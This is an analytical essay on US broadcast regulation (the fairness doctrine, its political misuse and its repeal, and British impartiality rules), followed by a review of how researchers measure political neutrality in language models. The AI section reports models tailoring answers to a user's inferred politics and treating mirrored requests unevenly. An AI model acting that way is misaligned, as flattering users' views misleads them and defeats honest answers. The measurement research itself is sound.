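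Defenders of the doctrine called these accounts self-serving, with some justification. The FCC replied that broadcasters who admit to avoiding controversy risk trouble with colleagues and the regulator. But these broadcasters were speaking to a regulator that plainly wanted to hear such admissions, in a proceeding that might free them from the rule. Some of the examples were also anonymous. The editorial survey proves little without a comparison, since many stations might not have wanted to publish opinions under any rules.

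The best evidence that the doctrine had a chilling effect came from groups that wanted to keep it. The Public Media Center, which helped campaigners use the doctrine, described a California vote on bottle deposits. A coalition supporting deposits wrote to all 500 stations in the state, urging them to refuse the industry's advertisements to avoid any fairness problem. Fewer than a third sold the industry time. In Miami, ten stations turned down tobacco advertisements after a similar letter. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which also supported the doctrine, complained that stations refused its advertisements to avoid fairness problems. These groups had no motive to invent a chilling effect, although their evidence concerns paid advertising on ballot measures more than news.

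Enforcement also required officials to examine programme content closely. The head of the FCC's Mass Media Bureau, James McKinney, testified that his staff compared tapes with local newspapers to decide whether an issue was controversial in a town that might be 2,000 miles away. They then timed each side with stopwatches, and had to judge whether an advertisement was really for nuclear power or for something related. Justice William Brennan had also objected that the doctrine favoured established opinions over new ones, because stations owed time only to significant viewpoints.

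### Repeal

The FCC left the doctrine in force in 1985 because it was unsure whether Congress had made it law in 1959. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1986 that Congress had not. Congress then passed a bill to make the doctrine law, but Reagan vetoed it in June 1987.

The FCC ended the doctrine on 4 August 1987 in a case about a television station in Syracuse, New York, which had broadcast advertisements for a nuclear power plant. In the repeal order, as quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest*, the FCC wrote that the doctrine "actually thwarts the purpose which it is designed to achieve". In 1989 the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. The court accepted the FCC's judgment that the rule no longer served the public interest, but courts defer to agencies on such questions, so it did not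 independently find that the doctrine had chilled speech.

The rules on personal attacks and political editorials lasted until 2000, when the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ordered the FCC to abolish them. The FCC deleted the doctrine's text from its regulations in 2011.

### Talk radio after 1987

If the doctrine had suppressed controversial programmes, there should have been more of them after it ended. Hazlett and Sosa tested this using an industry yearbook that lists each station's main formats. They counted news, talk and public affairs as informational.

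| Share of formats that were informational | 1975 | 1987 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM radio | 4.3% | 6.7% | 27.6% |
| FM radio | 4.6% | not given | 7.4% |

On AM the share rose by about 2 percentage points in the 12 years before repeal and by 21 points in the eight years after it. Hazlett and Sosa call this powerful evidence of a chilling effect. In an earlier article, *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), they explain the effect as a tax on controversial programmes, because a station might have to give opponents unpaid time for each one it aired.

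AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM, which sounds better and had more listeners by 1979. They needed something else to broadcast, and speech sounds nearly as good on AM as on FM. This probably explains why talk grew so much more on AM, although the doctrine had applied equally to both bands. But it does not explain the timing very well, because AM stations had been in trouble for years before informational formats began growing quickly.

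Satellites fit the timing better. Networks had sent programmes over rented phone lines, one at a time and at high cost. In the 1980s satellites let them send several at once for much less, and a small station could carry a national talk show without paying for a host, a producer and call screeners. Cheaper long-distance calls also made it practical for listeners across the country to phone the same programme. Rush Limbaugh's conservative show, which went national in August 1988, a year after repeal, needed both the satellites and the cheaper calls.

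Pienkny's figures confirm that the number of talk stations was flat before 1987, then rose from 127 to 633 in ten years. Talk radio grew most in places that had little of it in 1980, and those places later moved towards the Republicans. In presidential elections, the quarter of counties with the most predicted growth moved about 4 percentage points further towards them than the quarter with the least. This is decent evidence that talk radio changed votes. But cheap satellite programmes arrived and the doctrine ended in every market at roughly the same time, so comparing markets cannot show which contributed more to talk radio's growth.

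The format data also miss some programmes. The yearbook lists a format only if a station broadcasts it for more than 20 hours a week. Until 1981 the FCC expected AM stations to devote 8% of their time to news and other non-entertainment programmes, which is about 13 hours a week for a station that broadcasts around the clock. A music station could have dropped all of these programmes without changing its entry in the yearbook. The figures therefore show a boom in specialist talk stations, but not whether other stations broadcast more or less news.

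Repeal and technology probably both contributed to the increase in political argument on the radio. Satellites made national political talk cheap, and repeal let a station carry three hours of Limbaugh a day without worrying about finding time for his opponents. Little of the new programming was balanced. In 2010 eight of the ten most popular radio hosts were conservatives and none was a liberal. The doctrine probably failed if judged by the amount of controversial speech, but it looks better if the goal was for each station's audience to hear more than one side.

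### What citizens gained

Defenders can point to people who got on the air because of the doctrine, such as opponents of the California rent-control measure and anti-smoking campaigners. WLBT's black viewers relied partly on it when they challenged the station's licence. It was useful to conservatives too. Phyllis Schlafly used it in her campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. Accuracy in Media, the conservative group that had brought the complaint about NBC's pensions documentary, supported the doctrine well into the 1980s.

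Stations also kept covering disputes. The FCC conceded in 1985 that fear of the doctrine did not typically make broadcasters avoid all controversial issues, and Westinghouse, a large broadcaster, told the agency it supported the rule. Defenders argued that ordinary news coverage would usually have satisfied the second duty, and that many of the cancelled programmes would therefore not have broken the rule. That may be right, but a manager who misunderstood the rule would still have cancelled them.

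Access mostly went to people who knew how to ask for it. In one campaign over nuclear power, activists with a Washington lawyer filed a preliminary complaint against the largest local station on a Thursday night. By Friday night, every station that had carried the industry's advertisements was running the activists' advertisements for free. An ordinary listener with the same grievance would have received the five-page form. Some stations had said their news programmes already gave both sides, and nobody ever ruled on whether they were right.

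### Britain kept its rule

Under the Communications Act 2003, Britain still requires broadcasters to treat political controversies and current public policy with "due impartiality". Ofcom enforces the rule after programmes air. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme need not give every view equal time. Presenters may argue for their own opinions if the programme, or a linked series, adequately represents others.

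Britain's balance rule has not driven politics off television. One reason may be that Britain takes the duty to cover issues more seriously than the FCC did. The licences of the main commercial channels set minimum amounts of news and current affairs, so those channels cannot avoid complaints by not covering the issues. The BBC, which viewers fund through a licence fee, has similar obligations. The British case shows that a balance rule need not make broadcasters avoid political issues, but the comparison with the United States is imperfect because nearly all American stations were commercial.

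GB News, a channel launched in 2021 with opinionated presenters, has tested the rule's limits. Ofcom found that it had broken a related rule against politicians presenting news when Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, reported breaking stories on his talk show in 2023. In February 2025 the High Court quashed those findings. The judge held that this second rule covered only "news programmes" and that Ofcom had wrongly applied it to a current affairs programme that contained some news. Ofcom then proposed rewriting the rule to cover news in any kind of programme.

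In a separate case, Ofcom fined GB News £100,000 in October 2024 for a programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took questions from an audience with little challenge a few months before a general election. The channel had already gone to court over the finding, and Ofcom agreed not to enforce the fine until the court case was over.

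## Who turned broadcast rules to their own ends, and who avoided them?

Presidents, established broadcasters and organised campaigners all used American broadcasting rules to their own advantage. Others avoided the rules by dropping programmes, moving abroad or obeying only their exact wording. The best evidence of capture concerns the fairness complaints of 1963 and 1964, because the organisers later explained what they had done. Some equally famous stories depend much more on inference.

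### Roosevelt and the networks

Franklin Roosevelt believed that most newspapers opposed him, and he found radio much friendlier. Newspapers needed no licence, but radio stations had to renew theirs with the early FCC every six months, although the law allowed three years. The FCC's secretary, Herbert Pettey, had managed radio for Roosevelt's 1932 campaign and kept working with the Democratic National Committee after his appointment. Reason's *FDR's War Against the Press*, by the historian David Beito, also reports that NBC said it was limiting broadcasts "contrary to the policies of the United States government", and that a CBS vice-president promised to carry nothing critical of the administration.

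These statements show how much the networks wanted to please Roosevelt, but they do not record a threat. He was popular, and a network might have courted him without fearing for its stations' licences. According to *FDR weaponized the airwaves. Now Trump's FCC is doing it again* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the broadcasters' trade association promised when he was inaugurated to carry any speech of his at a moment's notice. If so, the industry volunteered before his officials had time to press anyone. It is still reasonable to infer that the networks feared the regulator, and people inferred this at the time. The trade magazine *Editor and Publisher* wrote that stations had "to dance to Government tunes".

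Roosevelt also had rivals for influence over the FCC. *The Shallow State* (Ernst 2019) describes how congressmen, network lobbyists and specialist lawyers pushed the agency around for most of the 1930s. Congressmen treated licences, like government jobs, as favours to trade for friendly coverage and campaign money. An FCC lawyer explained that granting one licence meant refusing another, and that both applicants would probably ask their congressmen to write to the agency. Roosevelt left this system alone in his first term because Congress valued it highly.

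In 1939 Roosevelt appointed James Lawrence Fly as chairman of the FCC. Fly hired better lawyers and cleaned up licensing, and Ernst argues that the agency then resisted illiberal policies from Roosevelt's administration. John (2025) adds that Roosevelt had hoped to limit newspaper publishers' ownership of radio stations, but that the FCC failed to do so. Roosevelt thus had strong influence over what the networks broadcast but less over the agency that licensed them. His influence over broadcasts depended on short licences, because a station that had to renew within six months always had reason to cooperate.

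### The campaign against right-wing radio

By the early 1960s, hundreds of small radio stations were selling time to right-wing commentators. One of the most popular was Carl McIntire, whose group later lost the licence of WXUR. In 1961 the brothers Walter, Roy and Victor Reuther, leaders of the car workers' union, sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy a 24-page list of ways to fight these programmes. It recommended tax audits of the broadcasters and fairness complaints against the stations that carried them. Robert Kennedy's office later sent the tax authorities a list of 18 groups to check. In August 1963 President Kennedy said in a recorded Oval Office conversation that the FCC "ought to be able to do something about Life Line", one of the programmes. Matzko describes these documents in the Cato Institute's *How JFK Censored Right-Wing Radio*.

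That summer Kennedy wanted the Senate to approve a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting nuclear tests. A committee formed at his request demanded reply time nearly every time McIntire or Billy James Hargis denounced the treaty on the air. One of its complaints led to the FCC's 1963 ruling on free replies to paid programmes. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, when only 66 were needed, so the committee's campaign probably did not decide the result, but it convinced Democrats that demanding reply time worked.

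Democrats used the fairness doctrine again in the 1964 election. *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (Friendly, 1976) draws on interviews with more than 75 people involved in this and later fairness cases. The Democratic National Committee paid for equipment to monitor programmes, prepared a kit on how to demand airtime, and set up a supposedly bipartisan organisation to hide its part. Bill Ruder, whose public relations firm helped run the campaign, told Friendly that the strategy was "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until stations found them too expensive. The organisation's chairman, Arthur Larson, admitted this had been wrong.

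Accounts differ on how much free airtime the Democrats won. Friendly reports that 1,035 letters produced 1,678 hours, while Matzko gives about 1,700 broadcasts. Matzko's figure is easier to believe, because Friendly's would mean more than an hour and a half per letter, and many of these programmes lasted 15 minutes. At that length, 1,700 broadcasts would total about 425 hours.

Wayne Phillips, who ran the campaign, told the Democratic committee that the free airtime mattered less than "inhibiting the political activity" of the right-wing programmes. The complaints did not have to concern false statements. In an example from another Cato Institute article, a commentator correctly accused President Johnson of exaggerating the Gulf of Tonkin incident to justify escalating the war in Vietnam, and the Democrats obtained free airtime to reply.

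The Red Lion case grew out of the same campaign. The Democratic committee had offered to buy 50,000 copies of Fred Cook's book about Barry Goldwater before it was published. By Cook's account, the committee also supplied most of his research material. After Hargis attacked Cook, the committee helped him write to the stations. This doesn't weaken Cook's legal claim, because Hargis had attacked him, but it does mean that one political party helped create the dispute that led to the Supreme Court's main statement of listeners' rights.

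The campaign's long-term effect is less certain. McIntire's programme fell from 398 stations in 1965 to 183 two years later, and Matzko blames fairness complaints. By then the Democratic committee had stopped, although the National Council of Churches and other groups continued. Goldwater's heavy defeat may also have reduced the programmes' income and audience, and nobody counted how many stations dropped McIntire for each reason. President Johnson's role is uncertain too. Friendly infers from the seniority of the people involved that the White House approved the scheme, and the public relations men said the party's treasurer kept Johnson informed.

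The doctrine suited such a campaign because a complainant could seek a reply at the station's expense for the price of a stamp. WGCB, the station in the Red Lion case, charged about $7.50 for 15 minutes. If it gave an opponent 15 minutes free, it earned $7.50 for 30 minutes of airtime, before any legal fees.

### Nixon and the *Washington Post*

On 15 September 1972, the day prosecutors announced the first Watergate indictments, President Nixon told two aides that "the main thing is the *Post* is going to have damnable, damnable problems". He pointed out that the *Washington Post*'s company owned a television station and would have to get its licence renewed. When one of the aides, John Dean, remarked that outsiders were applying for other companies' licences more often, Nixon replied that it would be "God damn active here", according to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording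 of a Meeting*. Nixon had thought about this before. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape Subject Log* for 9 August lists television licences, the *Post* and post-election plans among the subjects of a memorandum he dictated.

Around the New Year, three groups applied for the licence of the *Post*'s television station in Jacksonville, Florida, and a fourth applied for its station in Miami. Broadcasting's *Post-Newsweek first victim in 1973 challenge season* (1973) found that one applicant had been Nixon's chief fundraiser in Florida. Another had lent his house to Vice-President Agnew during the Republican convention. A former lawyer for Nixon's re-election committee had put the founders of a third group in touch with his old law firm.

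D'Alemberte (2002), in *A Rememberance of Courage*, concludes that the challengers wanted to punish the *Post* for its Watergate reporting. He helped defend the stations, so he is hardly neutral, but he has a good argument because only two of Florida's roughly 30 television stations faced challenges, and the *Post* owned both.

Some of the applicants also had their own reasons. Edward Ball, a wealthy financier, had clashed with the Jacksonville station, which supported a corporate income tax that he opposed. Another applicant had campaigned for George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, and accused the station of slanting the news. The head of the Miami group had joined an earlier bid for the same licence three years before, ahead of the Watergate scandal. The transcript proves that Nixon wanted the *Post* to suffer and saw its licences as a way to hurt it, but not that he or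 his staff recruited anyone. His press secretary denied that they had encouraged the Jacksonville applicants.

The FCC renewed both licences. Its chairman, Dean Burch, had once led the Republican Party, yet D'Alemberte praises his integrity. In 1973 the threat came from outside the agency, whereas since 2025 the FCC itself, under Brendan Carr, has pressured broadcasters.

The challenge was still expensive for the *Post*, which had to pay lawyers to oppose four applicants who had budgeted $850,000 between them for legal fees. Its share price also fell from $38 to about $17, though the licence dispute may explain only part of that, because American shares generally fell in 1973. Anyone could apply for a station's licence when it came up for renewal, and the public interest standard was vague enough to give every applicant something to argue about, so a president's friends could hurt a broadcaster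 even if the regulator behaved well.

### Did broadcasters get the law they wanted?

Historians and economists disagree about whether the industry captured the rules from the start. Coase thought Congress had misunderstood economics when it passed the Radio Act of 1927, but Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, argued that Congress acted knowingly.

His evidence begins with a 1926 court case in which a Chicago newspaper's radio station complained that a newcomer was interfering with its signal. The judge ruled that the older station had gained a right to its frequency by using it first, much as a settler could gain land by farming it, and ordered the newcomer to keep at least 50 kilocycles away. If other courts had agreed, stations could have owned their frequencies, as Coase later proposed. Within months, Congress rejected all private claims to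 frequencies and created a commission to license their use. Hazlett sees this as a bargain in which existing stations accepted supervision in the public interest and gained protection from new competitors, while politicians gained influence over what the stations broadcast.

We know the sequence of events but not the motives behind it. Hazlett suspects that Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, deliberately let interference get worse in 1926 so that Congress would act. A Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's later book quotes Hoover's complaint that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made it harder to get a law passed. The complaint is consistent with Hazlett's suspicion but doesn't prove that Hoover acted deliberately. Hoover had also just lost in court, and may have stopped enforcing his rules because he believed he no longer could.

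Moss and Fein (2003) read the congressional debates for *Radio Regulation Revisited* and found a different motive. Lawmakers feared that a few companies would buy up the frequencies and control political speech. Luther Johnson, a congressman from Texas, warned in 1926 that American politics would be "largely at the mercy of those who operate these stations". He argued that if a trust bought every newspaper, rivals could start new ones, but they could not create new frequencies. The Act also prohibited monopolies in radio and barred foreigners from holding licences. Moss and Fein point out that the ban on foreigners was unlikely to please existing owners, since it reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations.

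Politicians may say one thing in a debate and want another, and the ban on foreign owners probably did the industry little harm. In a later article with almost the same title, Hazlett (2014) adds that Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 Act after seven years of experience with it, which he treats as evidence of what Congress had intended. By then many small and educational stations had disappeared, and a Congress that mainly feared concentration might have been expected to object. But legislatures often keep a law because changing it is too much trouble. Fear of monopoly is a good explanation for Congress's refusal to sell frequencies, though the influence of existing stations better explains who did well afterwards.

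The industry did not always win. John argues that historians have been unfair to the early FCC, which under Fly loosened the networks' control over their affiliates and made NBC sell its second network, which became ABC. Ernst's account partly reconciles the two views by describing an agency that the networks intimidated until Fly arrived.

Cable television is a clearer case of protection. In the 1960s and 1970s the FCC restricted what cable companies could show, including major sporting events and, on premium channels, regular series. The official reason was that cable would take viewers from local stations and leave them unable to pay for news (Hazlett 2018, *Making the Fairness Doctrine Great Again*). In 1977 a federal appeals court struck down the limits on pay cable, partly because the FCC had not shown that the danger was real. The vague public interest standard helped again, because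 the FCC could describe a broadcaster's profits as a public benefit. There is a similar question about the Chinese companies that helped draft the standard for testing chatbots, but they have left far less evidence of their motives than Congress did.

### Complaints with a price

Organised groups discovered that a complaint could win them free airtime even if the FCC never ruled on it. Phillips told Friendly that the Democrats' volunteers had obtained replies on more than 500 radio programmes. The reasons stations agreed mostly have to be inferred. Like the stations that later gave anti-nuclear activists free advertisements, they may have expected to lose, or may have decided that giving away a few minutes was cheaper than contesting the complaint.

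Objecting to a licence renewal gave a group even more bargaining power. At the start of 1973, citizens' petitions were holding up the renewal of 143 radio and television licences, according to Broadcasting magazine. One station in South Carolina had waited more than three years, the normal length of a licence. Stations could keep broadcasting while they waited, but the uncertainty made it harder to borrow money or find a buyer. In 1969 KTAL, a television station in Texarkana, promised to change its hiring and programmes, and local black groups withdrew their petition.

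Many people would call the Texarkana agreement a success. The groups represented viewers whom the station had neglected, and the FCC had done little for such viewers in the WLBT case. But anyone with a lawyer could use the same power. D'Alemberte recalls that companies competing for a station's licence would typically withdraw if the station paid their legal fees, an idea that infuriated Katharine Graham, the *Post*'s owner.

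The FCC could reduce complainants' bargaining power by deciding cases quickly. In 1972 the United Church of Christ opposed the renewal of every television licence in Massachusetts, citing figures on the stations' hiring, and the FCC rejected the challenge in less than three months. Congress removed a bigger source of bargaining power in 1996, when it stopped outsiders from applying for a licence that the holder was trying to renew.

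### Silence, and a station across the border

The simplest way for a station to avoid the fairness doctrine was to broadcast nothing controversial, which the FCC hardly ever punished. In 1964 the Democrats counted on stations doing this. Martin Firestone, a lawyer who had worked for the FCC, predicted that many small stations would drop right-wing programmes if the letters continued all year.

John Brinkley, the goat-gland doctor, avoided American broadcast rules by moving to a station in Mexico. After the radio commission refused to renew his Kansas licence, he built XER in Villa Acuña, just across the Rio Grande from Texas, and it began broadcasting in 1931. Mexico had little reason to stop him, because the United States and Canada had divided the best frequencies between themselves and left it out. The station was eventually allowed to use 500,000 watts, ten times the normal American limit,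 and people across much of the United States could hear him.

At first Brinkley could speak from Kansas over a telephone line to the station in Mexico. In 1934 Congress made it illegal to send programmes from an American studio to a foreign station for broadcast back into the country without the FCC's permission. He then used recordings or spoke from the Mexican side. The American government could not close the station itself, and succeeded only through a treaty in which the countries of the region agreed to share frequencies and Mexico received some of its own. Mexico shut the station down in 1941, so Brinkley had kept selling his cures by radio for about ten years after losing his American licence.

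### Educational cartoons

The Children's Television Act of 1990 required the FCC to consider, when renewing a station's licence, whether the station had served children's "educational and informational needs". The FCC defined these needs so broadly that almost anything good for a child's development could count. In 1992 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, read stations' renewal applications. One station claimed that the cartoon *The Jetsons* taught children about life in the future. Another offered *G.I. Joe*, in which soldiers fight a terrorist organisation, as a lesson in resisting evil.

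These claims were ridiculous but not obviously illegal. Stations already owned the cartoons, while a real educational programme would cost money and might attract fewer viewers. The FCC had given stations a vague term and let them judge whether their own programmes fit it, much as X decided for itself whether Grok belonged in its risk reports.

### An actor's voice

British broadcasters had the opposite kind of rule. It was so exact that they could obey it and still broadcast what the government wanted to suppress. In October 1988 the government banned broadcasts of words spoken by representatives of 11 Northern Irish organisations. Most were armed groups, but the list included Sinn Féin, a legal political party linked to the Irish Republican Army. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, wanted to deprive terrorists of what she called the "oxygen of publicity".

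The Home Office confirmed that the ban covered a person's own voice but not reports of what they had said. Broadcasters therefore showed Gerry Adams, Sinn Féin's president, speaking, with an actor's voice reading his words. Some actors matched the lip movements so well that viewers might hardly notice the dubbing. The arrangement made the government look foolish and lasted until September 1994, two weeks after the IRA declared a ceasefire.

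The ban still had a serious effect. The Glasgow University Media Group found that Sinn Féin's television appearances fell by 63%, from 93 in the year before the ban began to 34 in the year after. Dubbing took time, and producers had to work out whether a speaker was representing the party or only belonged to it. Many evidently found it easier to interview somebody else. Determined journalists could use the ban's exact wording to get around it, but it continued to discourage everyone else from putting Sinn Féin on air.

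Ireland's ban left less room for this trick, because it covered reports of interviews as well as interviews. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, kept Sinn Féin members off the air even when they wanted to discuss unrelated subjects, including one who was the spokesman for striking bakery workers. Irish courts ruled in 1992 and 1993 that RTÉ had applied the ban too widely.

### When a rule became precise

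American regulators eventually fixed the children's television rule by making it measurable. From 1997, a station could expect approval of the children's television part of its licence renewal if it broadcast three hours of educational programmes a week. Each programme had to last at least half an hour, air regularly between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and have education as a significant purpose. Stations largely met the target, and they could no longer count *The Jetsons* towards it.

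The quality of the programmes was harder to control. In 2008 a study for Children Now, another advocacy group, rated 13% of the educational programmes it examined as highly educational, 63% as moderately educational and 23% as minimally educational. Broadcasters had more reason to supply the three hours that the FCC counted than to make them excellent. But about three-quarters of the programmes had at least moderate educational value, a clear improvement on the earlier claims.

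A clear rule was also easier to enforce. Univision, a Spanish-language network, counted a soap opera about twins who swap places towards its educational hours, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $24 million to settle the matter. The FCC would have found it much harder to win that much under the original definition, because a broadcaster could claim that almost any story about children helped young viewers' development.

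Subtitles for deaf viewers followed a similar course. Under a 1996 law, the FCC required broadcasters and cable channels to caption nearly all new English-language programmes by 2006, following a set timetable, and they largely did. Viewers then complained that many captions were late or full of mistakes, and in 2014 the FCC added standards for accuracy and timing. Unlike with the fairness doctrine, officials could check compliance with both rules without deciding which political opinions deserved airtime.

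## Can political neutrality be defined and tested in a model?

Researchers can measure several things that people mean by political neutrality, such as whether a model helps left-wing and right-wing users equally well. But a model can do well on one of these measures because it does badly on another. Scores also change a great deal with the wording of the questions. A regulator could certify how a model performed on a particular test, but not that the model is neutral.

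### Five meanings of neutrality

Suppose 60% of citizens support a yearly tax on fortunes above $50 million, but most studies find it would raise much less money than supporters claim. A user asks a chatbot for the case for and against the tax. The table shows how four possible answers fare under four meanings of neutrality.

| Answer | Balance among existing views | Fidelity to evidence | Refusal to take sides | Agreement with the median citizen |
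|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both cases equal space and repeats each side's revenue estimate without comment | Pass | Fail | Pass | No opinion to compare |
| Gives both cases and adds that most studies contradict the supporters' estimate | Disputed | Pass | Pass | No opinion to compare |
| Declines to discuss the tax | Fail | Nothing to check | Pass | No opinion to compare |
| Gives both cases accurately, then supports the tax as fair | Disputed | Pass | Fail | Pass |

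The table leaves out equal treatment of mirrored requests because a single answer isn't enough to judge it. A tester would ask for an essay in favour of the tax and, in a separate conversation, an essay against it, then compare the two. A model would pass if it argued both sides with equal skill, even though each essay would be one-sided, or if it refused both requests.

The American procurement principles require models to be both truthful and nonpartisan. The second answer in the table probably meets both requirements, but supporters of the tax might complain that the model singled out their claim for correction.

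A goal close to agreement with the median citizen has academic support, even though such agreement would put the model against 40% of the public in this example. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares models' answers with opinion polls. Its lead researcher, Shibani Santurkar, complained that some models express the dominant view of certain groups and underrepresent others, and said models should be "more closely aligned" with human opinion.

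### Approximating the impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that true neutrality is impossible, and that nobody could confirm it even if a developer achieved it. Judging a model by its effects would require knowing how its answers change people's politics, and judging it by its developer's intentions would require knowing the developer's real motives. Models also generate text partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average will still produce some slanted answers.

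They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a drawback. In a single response, a model can refuse to answer, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its answer as biased. Refusal is easy to understand but unhelpful. Labeling tells the user about the bias but doesn't remove it.

Across many answers, a developer can aim for uniform neutrality, in which the model responds in much the same way to every user, or reflective neutrality, in which it mirrors each user's own politics. These goals are opposites, so behaviour that meets one can fail the other. The remaining techniques are to publish a whole system's biases and to encourage a market of models with different biases.

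The argument shows that no one can certify that a model is politically neutral, but people can still measure particular kinds of slant and try to reduce them.

### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give the model a political quiz designed for people, such as the Political Compass, and see where its answers place it. Most such studies have put leading models on the left. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that users rarely make a chatbot choose from fixed answers, and expects bias to appear more subtly in longer text. According to *MillStone* (2025), Röttger and colleagues found serious problems with the quizzes and later tested eight models on 2.49 million open-ended prompts based on real conversations.

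The model's guess about who is asking can also change its score. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models several questionnaires, including questions from American opinion polls. On the 500 poll questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, the models' pattern of answers was closer to that of Democrats 70–77% of the time.

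The researchers then added one sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and the share fell to 14–43%, depending on the model. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. On their main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, partly because the models started so far left that they had little room to move further left.

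Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assume that a left-leaning person is asking. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models usually said it was a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. These self-reports may be wrong, but the shifts in the answers don't depend on them. The models do lean left under standard test conditions, but that doesn't show how they treat a Republican who has mentioned his politics.

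In ordinary use, the effect of the user's politics seems much smaller. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users send election questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. Memory's overall effect on slant was about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. These results are preliminary, but they come from the product that voters use, while most audits send questions through a developer interface (an API), where the model knows nothing about the user.

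The Princeton team found an outright endorsement of a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But in another test, researchers forbade hedging and told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used the API and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

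Both findings can be right, because a model may have a strong preference that it almost never expresses unprompted. Whether that makes it neutral depends on whether neutrality means having no preference or not expressing one.

### Thirty words or fewer

Testers can avoid fixed choices by asking open questions and checking which side's arguments appear in the reply. Schaul (2026) did this for the Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, using political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments, such as those for higher taxes on the wealthy, in 80% of its answers. Google's Gemini gave both sides' arguments more than 90% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

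But Schaul had told the models to write no more than 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second view. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and removed one condition at a time.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
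| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions on fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step removed questions whose supposedly right-wing answer has little Republican support, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Even an instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to make answers more one-sided, perhaps because essays usually argue for something, but the difference was within the margin of error.

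The post did not conclude that the models were neutral. When other AI models looked for subtler preferences in the answers to the remaining questions, they found at least some leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's, though most of these answers presented the other side properly. GPT-5.5 gave one-sided answers to 15.8% of the same questions, so a critic or defender of OpenAI could quote whichever figure suited them.

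### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published bias tests within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, while President Trump was campaigning against "woke AI". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Another OpenAI model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

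The older models scored up to 0.138, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than theirs. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones. Even OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero, so the scale has no practical point of perfect neutrality.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, and most people ask chatbots about things other than politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of political responses could show bias. The test also left out answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

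Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks the model to defend Democratic health policy and the other asks it to defend Republican health policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether both answers offer similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

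The model Anthropic used as the grader was also one of the models tested, though its own score was not the highest. A bigger problem is that Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt, which told them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can appreciably affect the scores.

### When mirrored answers differ in tone

High scores on Anthropic's test don't establish that a model is neutral, because a stricter test of mirrored requests gives much lower scores. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked models to praise and criticise matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering a more qualified critique instead. A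 user who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable and have no reason to suspect bias.

An AI judge compared the answers in each pair on 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistency, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 25.2%, where 100% is best. These models are newer than the ones Anthropic tested, so their lower scores are probably due to the stricter test rather than to the models getting worse.

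The judge also rated how helpful each answer was. Phan and colleagues call the average of these ratings "Helpfulness Consistency", but it doesn't compare answers with each other. A model that helped the left fully and the right not at all would score 50%, the same as a model that gave both sides half the help. The two scores therefore need to be read together, and neither shows which side a model favours.

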